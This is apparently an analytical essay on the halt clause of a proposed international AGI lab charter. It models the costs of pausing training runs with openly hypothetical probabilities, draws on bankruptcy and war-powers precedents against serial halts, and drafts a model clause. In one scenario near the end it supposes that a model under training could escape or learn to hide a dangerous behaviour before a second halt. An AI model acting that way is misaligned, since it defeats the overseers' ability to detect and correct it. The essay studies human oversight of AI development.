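Suppose an inquiry has a 30% chance of finishing by week 2, 60% by week 4, 80% by week 6, 90% by week 8 and 93% by week 12. The chance rises linearly between those points, and the remaining 7% of inquiries never finish. These figures are hypothetical because there were only a handful of inquiries in 2026, too few to give real frequencies.

With a four-week limit, an average of 85% of inquiries are still running during the first two weeks and 55% during the next two. The halt therefore lasts 2 × 0.85 + 2 × 0.55 = 2.8 weeks on average, which contributes 2.8c. It has a 40% chance of lapsing without an answer, which adds 4c if pH is 10c, for a total of 6.8c. The table gives totals for other limits and values of pH.

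| Limit | Chance of finishing | Average length of halt | Total if pH = 10c | Total if pH = 20c | Total if pH = 2c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No halt | 0% | 0 weeks | 10c | 20c | **2c** |
| 2 weeks | 30% | 1.7 weeks | 8.7c | 15.7c | 3.1c |
| 4 weeks | 60% | 2.8 weeks | 6.8c | 10.8c | 3.6c |
| 6 weeks | 80% | 3.4 weeks | 5.4c | 7.4c | 3.8c |
| 8 weeks | 90% | 3.7 weeks | **4.7c** | 5.7c | 3.9c |
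| 12 weeks | 93% | 4.04 weeks | 4.74c | **5.44c** | 4.18c |

When the expected harm, pH, is 10c, eight weeks is narrowly the best limit. Twelve weeks costs only 0.04c more, the equivalent of less than seven idle hours. Four weeks is clearly worse, costing 2.1c more than eight, or about $340 million at Epoch AI's central figure. If the expected harm is 20c, twelve weeks is better than eight, and if it is 2c, no halt is worth its cost.

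A halt becomes worthwhile when the expected harm, pH, reaches about 4.1c, or $670 million. If the members think the alarm has a 1% chance of being right, the harm would have to exceed about $67 billion, or $6.7 billion if they think the chance is 10%. Including the lost lead over competitors in c would raise both figures.

The result also depends on the inquiries still open after week 12. If they kept finishing at the slow pace of weeks 8 to 12, the last would end in about week 21. Waiting for all of them would then cost 4.4c, less than an eight-week limit would. But on day 0, nobody will know whether a slow inquiry will end.

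### What the model leaves out

Some members will use safety as a pretext to delay the run for other reasons. Suppose one halt in three is a pretext and lasts for the full period, while the others follow the worked case with pH at 10c. Six weeks is now best, with an average of 5.6c, compared with 5.8c for eight weeks. If half of all halts are pretexts, the members do better without the power to halt. A longer period also makes obstruction more valuable, so it may attract more pretexts.

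If every halt ended as soon as the investigators cleared the model, a halt called on a pretext would last no longer than the inquiry. Eight weeks would then be best again, at 4.2c, even if half of all halts were pretexts.

The voters need time as well. Ackerman advises constitution writers to plan for an attack that prevents the legislature from meeting, and cites Germany, where a joint committee of the two chambers can take their place. The nine founders could keep delegates at the lab who could meet within a day or two, but their governments would still want experts to check the findings. If that took a week, an eight-week halt would leave the investigators seven weeks, and their chance of finishing would drop from 90% to 85%. A 14-day halt would lose half its investigation time.

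The weekly cost and the possible harm can also change during a halt. OpenAI assessed its paused workloads one by one and let some resume before others, which reduced the cost of continuing the pause. A lab could also restart the whole run under closer monitoring. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models, far less than the cost of leaving everything idle. If monitoring reduced the expected harm from 10c to well below 4c, restarting at once would be better.

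Finally, the model assigns no value to an unfinished inquiry, although members can vote for more time based on a preliminary report.

### One 60-day period, or 14 days and an interim vote

A charter could give the triggering member 60 days at once, or give it 14 days and hold an interim vote on whether to continue until day 60. If every alarm is sincere and pH is 10c, the loss is 4.7c with the 60-day period and 8.7c with a halt that ends on day 14. An interim vote can then only make things worse, because each refusal to extend the halt restarts the training run before most inquiries have finished.

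The interim vote becomes useful if members can recognise pretexts. The next table again assumes that one halt in three is a pretext and runs as long as the rules allow.

| Arrangement | Sincere halts extended | Pretexts extended | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days, no interim vote | – | – | 6.0c |
| Vote on day 14 | 90% | 20% | 4.5c |
| Vote on day 14 | 50% | 50% | 6.2c |
| Vote on day 21 | 90% | 20% | 4.7c |
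| Vote on day 21 | 95% | 10% | 4.4c |

A confirming vote is much better than none if members usually judge correctly, but slightly worse than none if they do no better than chance. Waiting until day 21 is worthwhile only if the extra week improves their judgment. It probably would, because on day 14 they might have only the lab's own account, whereas by day 21 they could have read one from outside the lab.

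A three-week halt would also be easier for the partners to accept. At Epoch AI's central estimate, a 60-day halt on one member's authority would cost them $1.4 billion, and the United States would bear about $730 million of that under the equity shares MacAskill proposes. A 21-day halt would cost about $490 million, including about $250 million for the United States.

The interim vote should need only a simple majority, because it decides whether to give an unfinished inquiry more time. Under that rule, the five founders who supported the Dutch extension would have been enough. A larger majority makes more sense on day 60, when the investigators will have had time to test the alarm properly.

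This arrangement depends on counting votes by state. If votes were weighted by equity, all sincere halts that the United States opposed would end on day 21, at a cost of 7.8c each in the model. The smaller founders would then do better with the single 60-day period.

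## What would stop members from chaining halts, and what should the clause say?

A 21-day first period limits a single halt, but if the charter has no rule against serial halts, nine founders could each call one in turn and stop the lab for 189 days while losing every vote to confirm a halt. With 60-day periods they could stop it for 540 days, and with 14-day periods for 126. The table uses Epoch AI's central estimates for the cost of an idle one-gigawatt site and for how fast better algorithms reduce the computing a training run needs.

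| First period | Nine halts in a row | Cost of the idle site | Computing a new run would need to match the old one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 126 days | $2.9 billion | 68% |
| 21 days | 189 days | $4.4 billion | 57% |
| 60 days | 540 days | $12.6 billion | 20% |

Just three of the founders could stop a training run for about six months by calling 60-day halts one after another. That is two thirds of the length of the longest run that Epoch AI thinks worthwhile.

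### How US bankruptcy law treats repeat filers

When somebody files for bankruptcy in the United States, an automatic stay stops creditors from collecting debts or seizing property. It takes effect before a judge has looked at the case. *What Automatic Stay?* (Buchbinder, 2006) quotes a court's description of serial filers, who file repeatedly "just to daisy-chain automatic stays" and have no real intention of reorganising their debts.

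In 2005, Congress limited the stay for repeat filers. If a debtor files again within a year of a dismissed case, the stay ends after 30 days unless somebody shows that the new filing is in good faith, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. A third filing within the year brings no stay without such proof. The law presumes bad faith if, for example, the debtor's affairs have not changed substantially since the last case, as the law firm SoCal Advocates explains in *The effect of recent prior bankruptcy filings on the automatic stay*.

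Those limits apply to one debtor, so several people can get round them by taking turns filing for bankruptcy. In the U.S. Bankruptcy Court case *Harold Jon Jackson, Jr*, the occupants of a property faced eviction. Each time the party seeking the eviction got permission to proceed, a different person filed and delayed it again. The court ordered that future filings would not protect the property.

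An order of this kind binds everyone who files within the next two years, according to Corporate Counsel Business Journal's *Going offensive quick and aggressive responses bad faith bankruptcy filings*. To get one, the creditor must show a scheme to delay, hinder or defraud that involved either repeated filings or an unauthorised transfer of the property. Courts can infer the scheme from conduct. In *In re Town & Country Event Center LLC*, the U.S. Bankruptcy Court inferred it from the pattern of filings, as the case was the fourth filed over the same property in a year.

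A joint lab could likewise attach its limit to the training run, so that the limit would bind Germany as well as the Netherlands. The lab should be more willing than a bankruptcy court to make exceptions, because wrongly refusing a second halt may lead to an accident, whereas a creditor who waits too long loses money.

### Three ways to limit repetition

The first remedy is to forbid a second halt on the same grounds, much as Italy's Constitutional Court did with reissued decrees. But it is hard to decide which grounds count as new, because a model changes every day during training. A founder can always rerun the old test on the latest checkpoint and present the result as a new finding.

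A waiting period needs no such judgment, but one that binds only the triggering member, like the WTO's, would be nearly useless. If nine founders took turns calling 21-day halts, each would have 168 days between its own halts, so a waiting period of 168 days or less would let them keep the lab stopped forever. Even with the WTO's two-year minimum, they could stop it for a quarter of the time, or 68% with 60-day halts.

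A waiting period for the whole run would end the rotation, but a six-month wait could cover most of the training that remained.

The third remedy is to require a higher voting threshold for a new halt soon after one lapses. Ackerman's rule would still give each founder a first period before any vote, so the vote has to come before the new halt takes effect if it is to prevent serial halts. A founder with strong new evidence would then have to persuade several governments while training continued.

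| Remedy | A founder finds new evidence on day 40 | A second founder repeats the first one's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on the same grounds, for the whole run | It can halt the run if somebody accepts the evidence as new | The ban stops it |
| Waiting period for the triggering member | The triggering member must wait or ask an ally to act, and others can halt the run | Nothing stops it |
| Waiting period for the whole run | Nobody can halt the run | The wait stops it |
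| Vote before a repeat halt | It must win the vote first | It fails unless enough founders agree |

A ban on repeating a halt on the same grounds works best, provided somebody independent can apply it quickly. A joint lab should have standing investigators anyway, and comparing a new notice with the existing file is less work for them than investigating the alarm. The charter could let a repeat notice stop the run for 48 hours while they decide whether its grounds are new. A majority of founders should be able to overrule a refusal, because the investigators may be wrong.

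If each founder could send one repeat notice in the six months after a lapse, and the investigators rejected all nine notices, the founders could stop the run for 39 days in total. That would cost about $910 million, compared with $4.4 billion for the 189 days.

### Why a lapse may not restart anything

A halt can lapse without the run restarting, because restarting takes electricity, staff and access to the checkpoint. In MacAskill's plan, the founders host the data centres and have access to the kill switches, so a member could refuse to restart the run.

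Another obstacle in Forethought's plan is that the project would encrypt the model's parameters, if that proves feasible, and distribute parts among the founders. Two thirds of the founders, or six of nine, would have to agree to decrypt them. A note in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* suggests using Shamir's Secret Sharing, which hides a key as one point on a curve and gives each founder a different point. With a curve of degree five, any six founders can reconstruct the curve and find the key, while five learn nothing about it.

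If operators must decrypt a halted checkpoint before they can reload it, any four founders can keep the run stopped by withholding their parts of the key, even though the charter would make halts lapse by default. Belfield describes chips that need every party's cryptographic approval to start a workload. These would be worse, since a single founder could block the restart.

MacAskill wants the encryption to prevent a US takeover, so the founders could not simply drop it. They could instead agree, before a run begins, that operators may reload its checkpoints at the same sites without asking again. Nobody has shown that hardware could enforce such a limited permission at this scale.

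The lab's operators should restart training under a standing order that takes effect when the halt expires, and the director should have no power to delay the restart. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes a board of technical experts with binding authority over decisions such as training new models. Such a board could approve new runs, but if it also had to approve each restart, halts would again persist by default.

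The kill switches need a similar distinction. Operators should be able to reset a switch meant for short halts, but not one meant to stop a takeover, because a government seizing the lab might control the operators. The lab may therefore need both kinds, and using the second kind would amount to leaving the project.

Lukas Finnveden suggested a variant, described in the notes to MacAskill's plan, that would reduce the damage. Each founder would own a fixed fraction of the chips and could destroy only those. If the eight smaller founders split their half equally, a refusal by one of them would remove about 6% of the computing power, though an American refusal would still remove half.

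The consequences of a refusal have to be automatic, because a vote to impose them would probably fail. The draft treaty requires two thirds of the votes for enforcement, so the United States could block any penalty against itself with its 52%. Even to penalize the Netherlands, the other eight founders would have only 65.1% and would need votes from other shareholders.

If a founder refuses to accept the lapse, a suitable consequence would be to deduct the cost of the delay from its licence income. Each day of delay costs about $23 million for a whole idle gigawatt site and about $1.5 million for 6% of one. Unlike a penalty for false alarms, this charge would not deter honest ones, because a founder could avoid it by accepting the lapse. A government convinced that its partners were making a terrible mistake could still refuse and pay the charge.

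Money might not persuade the United States. MacAskill writes that other countries could push it into joining an international project by, for example, threatening to withhold chips or chipmaking machines. The smaller founders could make the same threat if a restart were refused, but that would be a drastic response to a dispute over one training run.

### A model clause

The following clause is for a lab with nine founders. The word "open" marks each choice that the evidence does not settle.

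1. A halt is any act by one or more founders that stops a training run or removes more than a tenth (open) of its computing, whatever they call it. Slowdowns by several founders count together.
2. Any founder may start a halt by sending the director a signed notice with its evidence. Within an hour (open), operators save a checkpoint, copy the logs, and stop the run and any test that gives the model access to outside systems.
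3. During a halt, nobody may change the model's parameters. Independent investigators may test it in a sealed facility, and may continue after the halt ends. The lab may use the remaining chips for other models. By day 7 (open), every founder gives the investigators all the evidence it holds.
4. The clock starts when the computing falls and counts calendar days. Nobody may pause it, restart it or change how it counts during a halt.
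5. The director must hold a vote on day 20 (open). Each founder has one vote (open), including the triggering member (open), and a majority of votes cast extends the halt from day 21 to day 60 (open). If fewer than five founders (open) vote, the halt continues for seven days (open), once, and they vote again.
6. The director must hold another vote before each later deadline. An extension of up to 60 days (open) then needs six founders and a majority of votes by equity (open).
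7. Without approval, the halt ends. If the investigators have confirmed the danger, by a standard agreed before the run began (open), it continues until six founders (open) vote to restart.
8. When a halt ends, operators restart the run within 24 hours (open) without further consent. A founder that prevents this pays for the delay (open) and cannot vote on halts until training resumes.
9. For 180 days (open) after a halt ends or its founder withdraws it, a new notice about the same run, or one continued from its checkpoints, stops training for only 48 hours (open). Each founder may send one such notice. It becomes a full halt if the investigators find new evidence that could change the decision, or if five founders (open) approve.

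### The reasons for each line

Line 1 defines a halt by its effect because a definition based on purpose is easy to escape. Brookings describes a 1980 opinion in which the Justice Department suggested that strictly defensive action might not count as introducing forces into hostilities. The Biden administration later relied on that idea in its campaign against the Houthis in Yemen. A founder could similarly call a halt an inspection or a power shortage. Slowdowns have to count together because otherwise nine founders could each withhold 9% of the chips, staying under the one-tenth threshold, and leave the lab with 19%. That threshold is a guess at how much routine disruption a lab should tolerate.

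Line 2 gives the director no power to refuse, as in the Dutch example. It also covers risky tests, because the attack on Hugging Face came from an evaluation. An hour should be enough to save a checkpoint, though a very large cluster may need a different limit.

Line 3 bans changes to the parameters so that nobody can continue training and call it testing. The deadline for evidence stops a founder from holding back three findings and using them for three halts. The 7 days come from the National Security Powers Act, one of the American reform bills. According to Just Security, it would require a first report on hostilities within 48 hours and a fuller one within a week. A founder may not be able to release intelligence from an ally that fast, so the deadline might need an exception.

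Line 4 expressly bans pauses and restarts because the Trump administration claimed both during the Iran war. IANS's *Trump’s Iran war authority faces scrutiny* (2026) reports that in July 2026 senators from both parties questioned the second 60-day period, which had already begun.

A majority can also avoid a deadline by changing which days count toward it. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a committee of the US House of Representatives has 15 calendar days to report a measure ending an emergency, and a floor vote must follow within three days. In March 2025 Republican leaders wanted to avoid voting on Trump's tariffs, so the House adopted a rule that the remaining days of the session would not count as calendar days. Roll Call's *House majority rules* (2025) notes that Democrats had used a similar tactic in 2021 to block votes on ending the Covid-19 emergency.

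The tariff block survived a vote in September 2025 only because the Speaker shortened it. When leaders tried to extend it again, one critic in the Congressional Record called it an "accounting trick". The House rejected the extension in February 2026, according to Roll Call's *House rejects rule that would block floor votes to end tariffs* (2026). By then, it had gone nearly a year without the votes the law was supposed to guarantee. If a joint lab's charter left the counting of days to ordinary procedure, the United States could pass such a rule alone.

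Line 5 makes the director responsible for the vote because a founder might ask too late. In a 2023 U.S. bankruptcy case, a debtor requested more time on the thirtieth day, which left no time for a hearing. The stay expired, and the court held that it had no authority to extend the stay. The 21-day and 60-day periods come from a model with invented probabilities, so real inquiries could justify different ones. Excluding the triggering member would make little difference if each founder has one vote.

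Line 6 adds the equity requirement as a concession to the United States, which could then end any halt after 60 days unless the danger is confirmed. Nobody knows whether this concession would be enough.

The default in line 7 reflects how rarely legislatures repeal emergencies. Roll Call reports that Congress has enacted only one measure ending a national emergency, which ended the Covid-19 emergency in 2023. In 2024 a Senate committee approved a bill that would end emergencies after 30 days unless Congress approved them, but the bill never reached the floor. The reversed default applies to confirmed dangers, where letting a halt lapse would be reckless. The hardest open choice is probably how much proof should trigger this exception, because it would be useless if the standard were too strict, while a standard that is too loose would give the investigators a veto.

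Lines 8 and 9 address the problems of restarting and repetition. Line 9 counts a withdrawn halt as ended because a founder could otherwise lift its halt on day 19 and call another on day 22. The 180-day period would cover two thirds of a nine-month training run. Bankruptcy law uses one year for repeat filers and two years for property orders, but a lab can't use those periods because they would outlast the run.

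### A true alarm, confirmed late

Suppose the Dutch alarm is correct, but by day 20 investigators still can't rule out the engineers' explanation, a fault in the test environment. The founders again vote five to two for an extension, which is enough under this clause, so the halt continues to day 60. The question is still unresolved at the second vote. The United States opposes a further extension, and its 52% is enough to block it under the equity requirement, so operators restart the run.

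The investigators keep working on the stored checkpoint, and on day 75 they rule out the engineers' explanation. The Netherlands sends a new notice, operators stop the run within the hour, and the investigators certify the evidence as new. Because they have also confirmed the danger, the halt now continues until six founders vote to end it. If the clause had imposed a 180-day waiting period on the whole run, no founder could have stopped the run alone until day 240.

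The clause still allowed 15 days of dangerous training. If the model had escaped or learned to hide the behaviour in that time, the second halt would have come too late. A longer extension would have prevented that training, at a cost of $163 million a week, but on day 60 nobody knew the inquiry was two weeks from an answer.

### An honest false alarm

Suppose instead that the engineers are right. Investigators find the fault on day 12, outside reviewers agree by day 17, and the Netherlands withdraws its notice on day 18. The founders hold no vote, and operators restart the run.

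The halt has cost about $420 million, of which the United States bears about $218 million and the Netherlands about $8 million. The Netherlands pays no penalty. If it had refused to accept the finding, the halt would probably have lapsed on day 21, at an additional cost of $70 million. If German evaluators discover an unrelated problem on day 40, the investigators can certify it and Germany gets a full 21 days.

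### A series of halts to help a rival

Suppose three founders have invested in a rival company outside the project and want to give it time to catch up. One sends a notice based on a weak test result and gets a 21-day halt, but loses the vote on day 20. The second and third founders then send the same claim, and the investigators reject each within 48 hours. The run stops for 25 days in total, instead of 63 days for three full halts. If the rival's time horizon doubles every four months, it grows by about 15% during the delay instead of 43%.

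Next, two of the three announce maintenance at the data centres they host. The centres together hold about 12% of the chips, so the slowdown counts as a halt and the limits on repetition apply. Maintenance by a single host would remove only 6% of the chips, which is below the threshold, and would cost the lab about $10 million a week.

The founders would do better to look for new evidence. Any large model behaves oddly in some test, and an evaluator who runs enough tests will find new results. The investigators would have to judge whether each result could change the decision. They could treat a long series of weak notices as a sign of obstruction, as the judge did in the Town & Country case, but a founder that tests the model more carefully than its partners would also send many notices.
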